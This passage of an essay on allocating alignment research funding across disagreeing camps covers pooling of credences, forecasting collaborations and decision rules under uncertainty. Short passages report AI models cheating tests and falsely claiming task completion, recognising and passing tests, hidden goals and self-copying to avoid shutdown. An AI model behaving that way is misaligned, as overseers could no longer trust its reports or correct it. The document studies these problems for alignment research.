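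The best argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether a group combines its members' credences before or after they learn something. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, has the duellists consider three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man's credences are 85, 5 and 10 per cent, and the second man's are 15, 15 and 70, so the averages are 50, 10 and 40. They then learn that neither has a better weapon. If the group updates its average, its credence that the first man is stronger becomes 83 per cent. If each man updates first and the group then averages the results, it becomes 72 per cent. Geometric pooling gives 80 per cent either way. Dietrich proves that only geometric rules always give the same result in either order while also preserving unanimous beliefs and changing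 smoothly with the members' credences.

A funder can keep using arithmetic means and avoid the inconsistency if it adjusts the weights according to how well each person predicted the evidence, as in Critch's result. The first man gave the weapons a 90 per cent chance of being equal and the second gave them 30 per cent, so equal weights should become 0.75 and 0.25. The average of their updated credences is then 83 per cent, as it should be. The inconsistency comes from returning to equal weights after the evidence has favoured one of them.

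Arithmetic means also depend less on how the funder divides up the possibilities. Merging the easy and intermediate worlds lowers the geometrically pooled credence in the hard world from 44.0 to 43.3 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The arithmetic mean stays at 45 per cent. Dietrich doubts that this advantage holds reliably in practice, since people tend to revise their credences when they start using a finer list of possibilities.

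The choice also depends on what the credences represent. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts whose probabilities are 1 and 10 per cent, and someone who doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2 per cent. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be. The difference matters most for safety. Few people would drive across a bridge if one engineer thought it had a 50 per cent chance of collapsing today and another thought the chance was one in a billion, even though the geometric mean of odds gives a chance of only about one in 32,000.

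Geometric pooling is more attractive if an extreme credence reflects strong evidence, but it also gives extreme credences a lot of influence. If the confident camp lowered its credence in the hard world from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the geometric result would fall from 9 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. Alignment camps often rely on incompatible pictures of what training does to a model, so it seems more natural to treat their views as rival theories, one of which may be roughly right. That favours the arithmetic mean. Under either rule, a funder who thinks one camp has much better evidence should give that camp more weight.

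Neither rule works well if people have private evidence. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls. If 5 per cent of the balls are white and both people drew one, each will answer 5 per cent, because that is the chance that the other also drew white. Any average of their answers is 5 per cent. But only someone who had drawn a white ball would give that answer, so the observer can work out that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

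*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, since people may agree on a choice they would all reject if they pooled their private information. In alignment, that information might include unpublished experiments or years of experience with a method. A funder should therefore get the camps to share their evidence before averaging their credences. In the urn example, the two people would agree as soon as each heard the other's answer.

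### Who sets the weights

None of these results determines the initial weights. Critch points out that a plan that ignores one party entirely is still Pareto optimal. The funder could weight the camps equally, but the result would depend on how it counts them, since the pessimists would gain weight by splitting into two groups. It could rely on past predictions, although a camp may have been right about current models for reasons that don't apply to far more capable ones. The weights ultimately express how much the funder trusts each camp.

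Averaging also gives the camps a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the optimist knows that the funder will use equal weights, and she claims to be certain that the world is intermediate. The averages become 0.2525 for current methods, 0.2575 for interpretability and about 0.241 for theory, so the funder chooses interpretability instead of theory. By the optimist's real credences, interpretability is worth 0.19 points and theory only 0.145. Critch lists this kind of misreporting among the problems that his approach leaves open. If the optimist had her own budget, she would have no reason to lie about her credences, because nobody would need to ask for them.

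There are other reasons to ask the camps for advice instead of probabilities. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, richard_ngo (2022) considers people who can't fit several worldviews into one coherent picture. He argues for deferring to each worldview's advice about what to do, and thinks this avoids several bad consequences of deferring to its credences. A funder could do this by giving each worldview a share of the money. Another reason is that an experienced researcher may well know which project to fund next without having a meaningful credence in "the intermediate world".

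This only partly revives the case for buckets. Honest, usable credences are hard to get, which is a form of practical incommensurability, and separate budgets reduce the need for them. But a funder needs the same judgement about the camps to set budget sizes as to set weights, and the split may leave both camps worse off. The funder can limit exaggeration in other ways, such as asking for the arguments and evidence behind each credence and forming its own credence from them, or comparing the camps' public predictions with what happens.

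## Whether evidence brings the camps together

A funder has to average the camps' credences only while they differ. If the camps disagree about facts, shared evidence should bring their credences closer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann that makes this precise. Suppose two rational people start with identical credences and update them by the rules of probability. If their rationality and current credences are common knowledge, their current credences must be identical too. Real people start from different credences, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that alignment researchers will agree, but it does mean a lasting factual disagreement between well-informed people needs an explanation.

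### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the project and recruited the participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

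Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
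| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments explain only part of the change. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

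FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main dispute, and usually wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if testers didn't find these abilities, because AI would have progressed for years without showing them. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

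The groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other's views. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. This reliance on peers could also make a whole camp slow to change its views, if its members all wait for one another.

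Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over the next thousand years, but the concerned group expected the harm much sooner. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the assumption that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

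The project was small and, like Field's survey, did not compare supporters of rival alignment agendas. The results may therefore be better evidence of how hard it is to settle such questions by argument than of what separates one agenda from another.

Slow convergence is also common in other research. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. Another 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer, for instance that they had learned when each side's theory holds. This does not show that the scientists lacked a common scale for comparing their theories.

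### Agreement about the next few years

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had tried something similar in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In September 2025, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who thought extinction from AI much less likely than the experts did, had underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

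Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much long-term risk people saw. A funder who adjusts the camps' weights by their past predictions would therefore have little reason to give the more worried experts much more weight.

A later exchange was between the teams behind two influential 2025 accounts of AI's future. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within about ten years, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, like those of electricity. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none, as they recount in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

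Both teams thought that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, and that AI able to do virtually everything as well as top humans would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. But they disagreed "wildly" about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other ways of controlling AI to help, while the *AI 2027* team expects those to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the *AI 2027* team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic".

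When two camps agree about the near future, events are less likely to settle what they disagree about. The optimist's credence in the hard world is 20 per cent and the pessimist's is 70. Suppose both think next year's models are equally likely to pass or fail some test. A failure would raise their credences to 30 and 90 per cent, and a pass would lower them to 10 and 50. The gap of 50 points would become 60 or 40, which is still 50 on average. The average gap stays the same for any test on which the two give the same odds, because a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she expects to have afterwards.

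Now suppose the pessimist thinks a failure is 80 per cent likely and the optimist thinks it is 20 per cent likely. A failure would move the pessimist to 75 per cent and the optimist to 60, narrowing the gap to 15 points. A pass would move them to 50 and 10, narrowing it to 40 points. People can expect a test to bring them together only if they disagree beforehand about how it will turn out.

The *Asterisk* essay said that its signatories were working on metrics to show which of their two futures was approaching. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and fifteen other researchers introduced CRUX, a project for evaluating advanced AI (Princeton, *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities*, 2026). The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the essay are not among them. CRUX measures what AI systems can do, which may help with the dispute about speed but would reveal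 less about how hard those systems are to align.

### Recent results on how hard alignment is

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that developers' experience with fixing safety problems could be evidence of how hard alignment is. Alignment may be hard if they struggle to get rid of reward hacking, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and relatively easy if they find remedies that keep working reliably as models grow.

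By this standard, an experiment from August 2026 favours the optimists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model and tried each for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the resulting models and disqualified any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities.

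The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. These methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The conditions favoured the agents, though. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop ideas but could not test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

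An optimist can see this as a step towards the automated alignment research that Leike hopes for. A pessimist can reply that the agents mostly trained models with two to seven billion parameters, which are unlikely to have long-term goals to hide. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but the pessimist worries about systems more capable than the people testing them.

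Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment research can't be measured this way. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about its behaviour when the stakes are real.

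They then have to combine many results that may share the same mistake. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous system. The chance that all three pass it is 0.1 per cent if the tests err independently, but 10 per cent if they always err together. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI model do much of the research. Because training rewards work that people approve of, the remaining errors will also tend to be ones people miss. The resulting safety assessment could be badly wrong even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

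They cite early signs from impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. Optimists may be reassured that researchers could detect and count these failures, while pessimists may be more concerned that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, which people will find more difficult to check.

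The experiment and the argument are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and say the argument doesn't cover their own work, because a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, decides whether a fix works. So the August result should raise a funder's confidence that researchers can fix failures they know how to measure, but it is little evidence about whether people can check the rest. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that comes somewhat closer to that question, AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

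There is also some new evidence on the dispute about hidden goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' errors are systematic or random. An error is systematic if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect if it were consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and random if its answer changes from one attempt to the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family questions on science, coding and safety, usually at least 30 times each, and calculated what share of the error was random. That share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

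Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their results are some evidence against hidden goals, but the systematic part of a model's error can be harmful even when most of the error is random. Suppose a model's error is 0.10, of which 0.08 is random and 0.02 systematic. If a developer averages eight independent attempts, the random part falls to 0.01 and the systematic part stays at 0.02, so two thirds of the remaining error is systematic. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced the random share. A pessimist might add that a science question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a hidden goal.

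Both camps can also reasonably discount results that nobody has checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for independent verification in ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie presents the study as a pilot because ten papers are too few for a precise estimate.

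### How much a good result should change

Even a well-verified result may be uninformative. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look optimistic at first and that the signs of it "may be sudden and hard to spot". Navaie describes the underlying difficulty as having to prove that something is absent.

Suppose a funder starts with the equally weighted credences, which put the hard world at 45 per cent, and current models then do well in safety tests. The funder thinks such results had a probability of 0.9 in the easy and intermediate worlds and 0.8 in the hard one. The new credence in the hard world is:

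(0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9) = 0.36 / 0.855 ≈ 42 per cent

If good results had a probability of only 0.3 in the hard world, the same calculation would give 0.135 / 0.63, or about 21 per cent. The optimist and the pessimist would move as follows:

| Credence in the hard world | Optimist | Equal weights | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| After good results, if their probability in the hard world was 0.8 | 18% | 42% | 67% |
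| After good results, if their probability in the hard world was 0.3 | 8% | 21% | 44% |

The first test barely narrows the 50-point gap between the pessimist and the optimist, and the second cuts it to about 36 points. This assumes that they agree on how informative the test is. If the pessimist thinks the right figure is 0.8 and the optimist thinks it is 0.3, the same good results will take them to 67 and 8 per cent. They will then be further apart than they began, even though both updated correctly by their own assumptions.

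The two tests also differ greatly in practical value. In the earlier example, theory was the best agenda for a funder with the equally weighted credences. It remains the best after either result of the less informative test, so the funder gains nothing by running that test. After good results in the more informative test, current methods would remove 0.239 points of risk per $10 million and theory only 0.155, so the funder should switch to current methods. After bad results it should stay with theory. Choosing after this test would remove 0.342 points on average, compared with 0.289 without it. If returns are constant, a funder with $10 million could spend up to about $1.5 million on the test and still remove more risk than it would without the test.

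Repeating a weak test helps only if each repetition adds something new. Ten good results from independent tests of the first kind would lower the funder's credence from 45 to 20 per cent. But a model that had learned to recognise tests would pass all ten for the same reason, so the other nine results would add almost no evidence to the first. Repetition also helps little if the tests differ too much from real use. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so a company that deploys teams can't assume that test results for single agents apply to them.

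Researchers might be able to measure how informative a test is by using the deliberately misaligned models that Hubinger favours. If they plant hidden goals in 100 models and an audit catches 70, a dangerous model of that kind has about a 30% chance of passing. Goals that arise naturally, or in a more capable model, might be harder to find. But the optimist and the pessimist could each predict how many planted goals the audit would catch, and would have reason to revise their views if their predictions were wrong.

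### Unresolved or incommensurable

Slow convergence is weak evidence about whether the camps share a common scale. They would converge slowly if they had no common scale, but also if they shared one and lacked informative tests. A good test result is weak evidence for the same reason when it is almost as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

Other features of the FRI project distinguish between the two explanations. Every participant estimated the probability of the same carefully defined event, so estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent can be compared directly. Participants could also name observations that would change their minds. For at least half of each group, at least one question was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as asking an oracle whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. An example is a question about an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening, which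 would lower a concerned participant's estimate from 25 to 6.2 per cent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. No forecasting question could provide such evidence in a dispute about how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's.

To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the median sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, but three independent observations that were each seven times as likely would take the sceptic to 29 per cent. In the worked example, bad results on the more informative test are seven times as likely in the hard world as elsewhere. A few good tests could therefore move even people who are very far apart, if researchers could devise them.

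Factual disputes in other sciences have lasted decades because no such test was available. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted it without much evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The question had a correct answer all along, and anyone who doubted the aether in 1850 could have assigned it a probability.

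The FRI results show that it matters which harms and what time period a common scale covers. The groups were far apart on extinction or collapse by 2100 but fairly close on a wider set of harms over a thousand years. Camps that count different harms can disagree about grants even when their credences are identical, as in the example of takeover and dictatorship.

Funders also can't wait for the tests. FRI's next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be answered in 2030, and most of the money for alignment research before then will have to be spent without those answers. A funder can still compare the agendas, but without tests its choice depends more on where its credences come from. The FRI groups also differed on this. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for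 predicting the future.

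## When the probabilities themselves are in dispute

A funder who combines the camps' credences takes a side in this disagreement too, because how likely someone thinks the hard world is depends largely on how far they trust theoretical arguments. The best defence of buckets in a factual dispute is therefore that, even if alignment has a definite level of difficulty and each agenda has a definite effect on risk, a funder has no fair way to put probabilities on them.

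### Estimates that take one side's method for granted

In the disputes about animals and the long-term future, some people distrust explicit estimates, and Open Philanthropy thought it "question-begging" to answer them with another one.

Something similar can happen with alignment agendas. Suppose the optimist is an experimentalist, who thinks that only tests on real models should move anyone's credences very far. The pessimist is a theorist, who thinks general arguments about training are a better guide to systems that don't exist yet. As before, their credences in the hard world are 20 and 70 per cent. Call this credence h, and to keep the sums simple, suppose everyone gives the easy and intermediate worlds the optimist's ratio of 3 to 5. With the earlier table of effects, $10 million removes this many percentage points of risk:

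- Current methods: 0.2875 × (1 − h)
- Interpretability: 0.1875 × (1 − h) + 0.2 × h
- Theory: 0.03125 × (1 − h) + 0.6 × h

Theory beats current methods if h is above about 0.30, and interpretability never comes first.

A funder who doesn't know whose standard of evidence is right might give the theorist's a probability of q. Its credence in the hard world is then 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.5q, which exceeds 0.30 once q is above about 0.2. So a funder who thinks the theorist's standard has only a one in four chance of being right should still give theory all the money. The experimentalist will feel that this misses her point, since she doubts that funders should base any spending on untested arguments, and this one has based its whole budget on them because they might be right.

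The funder could instead compare how well each standard has predicted the behavior of AI systems. But this judges both standards by the experimentalist's own test, and the theorist can reply that success in predicting weak systems is little evidence about much stronger ones.

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, connects such difficulties to epistemic circularity, the old philosophical problem that nobody can show a source of knowledge is reliable without already relying on something. Everyone therefore has to start from assumptions whose probability they can't properly assess. Worley suggests choosing the assumptions that would do the least damage if they were false. Wrongly trusting an alignment scheme may cause a catastrophe, while wrongly dismissing a workable one loses comparatively little, so Worley would rather ignore some research programmes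 that would have succeeded than pursue ones that unexpectedly fail.

This answer to disputed credences applies one rule to everyone, without separate budgets. But it suits decisions about using an AI system better than decisions about research grants. A funder that supports a scheme that doesn't work loses only the money, as long as nobody relies on the scheme.

Without changing any of its credences, a funder can also accept Navaie's proposal that researchers examine every safety claim as though it were false. The proposal concerns when people may treat a system as safe, and a funder can pay for work on claims that nobody has yet established. The standard is strict because a success rate of 99.9 per cent, which is excellent in most AI research, could still allow a catastrophe in alignment. Navaie compares this to commercial aviation, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a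 billion flight hours. The proposal sets no such figure for alignment, which lacks past data and well-defined failure modes.

Open Philanthropy's objection is also weaker against experimentalists who will state probabilities. They disagree with theorists about where the numbers should come from, but how well abstract arguments predict AI behaviour is a factual question. Both sides can look at past cases, such as the mistaken expectation that neural networks would get stuck on poor solutions. The objection is strongest against people who reject such probabilities altogether.

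### Risk estimates without a foundation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a poker player can deduce the odds from the cards in the deck. They argue that a catastrophe caused by AI has no similar past events and no reliable model, which leaves forecasters with only the third way, their own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

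Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1 per cent. The more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

That argument applies only to very small probabilities, and the optimist and the pessimist are 50 points apart. Suppose one of them gave 20 per cent and the other 70 per cent to each of ten unrelated events whose true probability was 20 per cent. The one who said 20 per cent would score better about 97 per cent of the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events still applies, because a funder doesn't have ten events comparable to the arrival of superintelligence with which to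 settle the dispute this way.

They object to governments basing policy on these estimates. They accept forecasting as research and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Part of their reasoning is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That reason doesn't apply to a foundation that funds interpretability, since its grants don't restrict anyone.

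In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their criticism to the rest of the expected value calculation, arguing that nobody knows how large the effects of AI policies would be, or even whether some would help or harm. They recommend policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them were wrong. No agenda in the table has a negative effect, so all of them pass this test, and the test can't rank them.

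They also call research funding "an area in which compromise is healthy". They want more money for research on questions that would matter if AI develops like earlier technologies, such as how attackers actually use it. This is close to a case for funding rival worldviews without first assigning them probabilities, but it leaves open how much each should receive.

They describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, interpretations of evidence and methods of reasoning that reinforce one another. This description also helps explain why a shared calculation can seem unfair. If alignment agendas are bundles of this kind, a researcher asked to score her rivals' grants will use the same methods that led her to her own agenda.

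### A range of credences

A funder might use probabilities without insisting on a single number. Philosophers have explored this idea in connection with cluelessness, the problem that an action's indirect effects may matter more than its direct ones while being much harder to judge. For example, saving people from malaria affects the size of the population, and so may affect the distant future.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses the view that people should simply estimate these effects and choose the option with the highest expected value. Gregory Lewis reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) that she calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct. But she thinks the problem may be deeper, and explores imprecise credences as an alternative.

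Mogensen (2020) goes further in *Maximal cluelessness*, arguing that nobody can reasonably reduce such deep uncertainty to a precise probability. He instead uses a range of credences with the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every credence in the range. He thinks this rule would permit a donor to choose either the Against Malaria Foundation or a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes both the long-term future and our uncertainty seriously while supporting effective altruists' usual priorities.

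The same rule leaves the alignment agendas unranked if the funder can say only that h is between 0.1 and 0.7. Current methods are better at one end of the range and theory is better at the other:

| Use of $10 million (points of risk removed) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 0.259 | 0.173 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Interpretability | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
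| Theory | 0.088 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.088 |
| Half current methods, half theory | 0.173 | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.173 |
| 66% current methods, 34% theory | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

Under maximality, the funder may give all its money to current methods, give it all to theory, or divide it between them in any proportion, including equally. It may not spend everything on interpretability, because the plan in the last row does better at every probability in the range.

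### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a wide range of credences covers only the worlds that somebody has listed. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that people are unaware of many consequences of their actions and understand others too coarsely to evaluate them. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, impartially considered, a person needs grounds for thinking that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all those consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
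2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

Nobody is therefore justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

A table of effects can be incomplete in a similar way. Someone who drew one up before researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback might not have considered that safety research could make AI more profitable and so speed up its development. DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects of different agendas cancel out, because not knowing their direction doesn't make them exactly balanced, and each new discovery would upset such a balance.

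He does think people can trust their comparisons when they understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A funder that counts only the risk of an AI takeover before 2100 needs to know far less than one that weighs effects on the whole cosmos. But work on superintelligence doesn't meet either condition very well.

This argument doesn't justify buckets, because if a funder knows too little to prefer theory to current methods, it also has no grounds for preferring an equal split to either one.

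A single calculation can also allow for the unknown. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows her picture of the world may be incomplete. She can't describe the surprises ahead, but she estimates how likely each action is to produce one, and how well things would go if the surprise forced her to abandon her current beliefs.

The funder who gave the optimist and the pessimist equal weight valued theory at 0.289 points and interpretability at 0.2025. Suppose the funder also sees a 30 per cent chance that interpretability would reveal that its whole list of hypotheses is wrong, sees a 10 per cent chance that theory would, and values such a discovery at 0.7 points. In a simple version of the model, interpretability is then worth 0.7 × 0.2025 + 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.35 points, and theory about 0.33. The funder should switch to interpretability because of what the research might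 reveal, even though the funder can't say what that would be. DiGiovanni objects that any precise value for an outcome nobody can describe is arbitrary. This is a fair criticism of the 0.7, but dividing the budget wouldn't make that figure less arbitrary.

### Choosing by the worst case

A funder that accepts a range of credences still has to choose how to spend its money. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this, called maxmin. The funder calculates each plan's expected value under every credence in the range, then picks the plan whose lowest expected value is highest.

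If a share x of the $10 million goes to current methods and the rest to theory, the plan removes 0.088 + 0.171x points when h is 0.1, and 0.429 − 0.343x points when h is 0.7. Raising x increases the first figure and reduces the second, so the worst case is best when the two are equal, at an x of about 0.66. The funder then expects to remove about 0.201 points whatever the value of h, which is a complete hedge made with one table and one unit for every grant.

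A related rule, minimax regret, can produce worldview diversification. A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan would have. Suppose a funder knows only that cause A's value per dollar lies between 0 and M, and cause B's between 0 and N. The funder gives A a share x of the money.

1. If A turns out to be worth M and B nothing, the regret per dollar of the budget is (1 − x) × M.
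2. If B turns out to be worth N and A nothing, the regret is x × N.
3. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal, so x = M / (M + N).

Each cause therefore receives money in proportion to the most it might achieve. A funder that minimised its average regret would instead give all its money to the cause with the higher expected value, because each dollar moved there has the same effect as the last.

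In the table of effects, current methods can remove at most 0.4 points and theory at most 0.6, so the formula divides the money 40 to 60. But these maximums are guesses about extreme cases. If someone persuades the funder that theory could remove 1.2 points, theory's share rises to 75 per cent, even if everyone considers an effect that large very unlikely.

Cautious rules can also conflict. If the funder applies minimax regret to the same range of 0.1 to 0.7, it should put 33 per cent into current methods and 67 per cent into theory, almost exactly the reverse of the maxmin plan. The split favours theory because wrongly choosing current methods loses 0.343 points when h is 0.7, about twice the loss from wrongly choosing theory when h is 0.1. Two cautious funders could therefore agree on every effect and on the range of credences, yet one could put most of its money into current methods and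 the other into theory.

Some people defend diversification by appealing to risk aversion, here meaning that each additional benefit counts for less than the one before. This is hard to justify when the benefits go to different people. Suppose a village engineer can either take a 60 per cent chance of supplying water to two households, with nothing otherwise, or certainly supply one of them, chosen by a coin toss. If she is risk-averse enough, she will pick the coin toss, even though each household would prefer a 60 per cent chance of water to a 50 per cent chance.

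Risk aversion also makes no difference if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Anyone who wants to avoid catastrophe will prefer the plan that makes it least likely, however much they dislike risk. The case for hedging between alignment agendas therefore has to come from doubt about the probabilities.

### What caution costs

The maxmin plan gives up some expected value in return for its guarantee. If h is really 0.4, theory removes 0.259 points and the maxmin plan removes 0.201, about 22 per cent less.

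The choice can also depend heavily on the range's endpoints. With a range of 0.29 to 0.7, maxmin gives theory 34 per cent of the money, but with a range of 0.31 to 0.7, it gives theory all of it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a similar objection to maximality. Credences probably shade from plausible to implausible with no sharp boundary, so the verdict may depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

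*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks when people should suspend judgement instead of trusting their best guesses. DiGiovanni would do so when a comparison seems to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. By that standard, a funder whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.7 shouldn't trust its preference between theory and current methods, but one with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 can.

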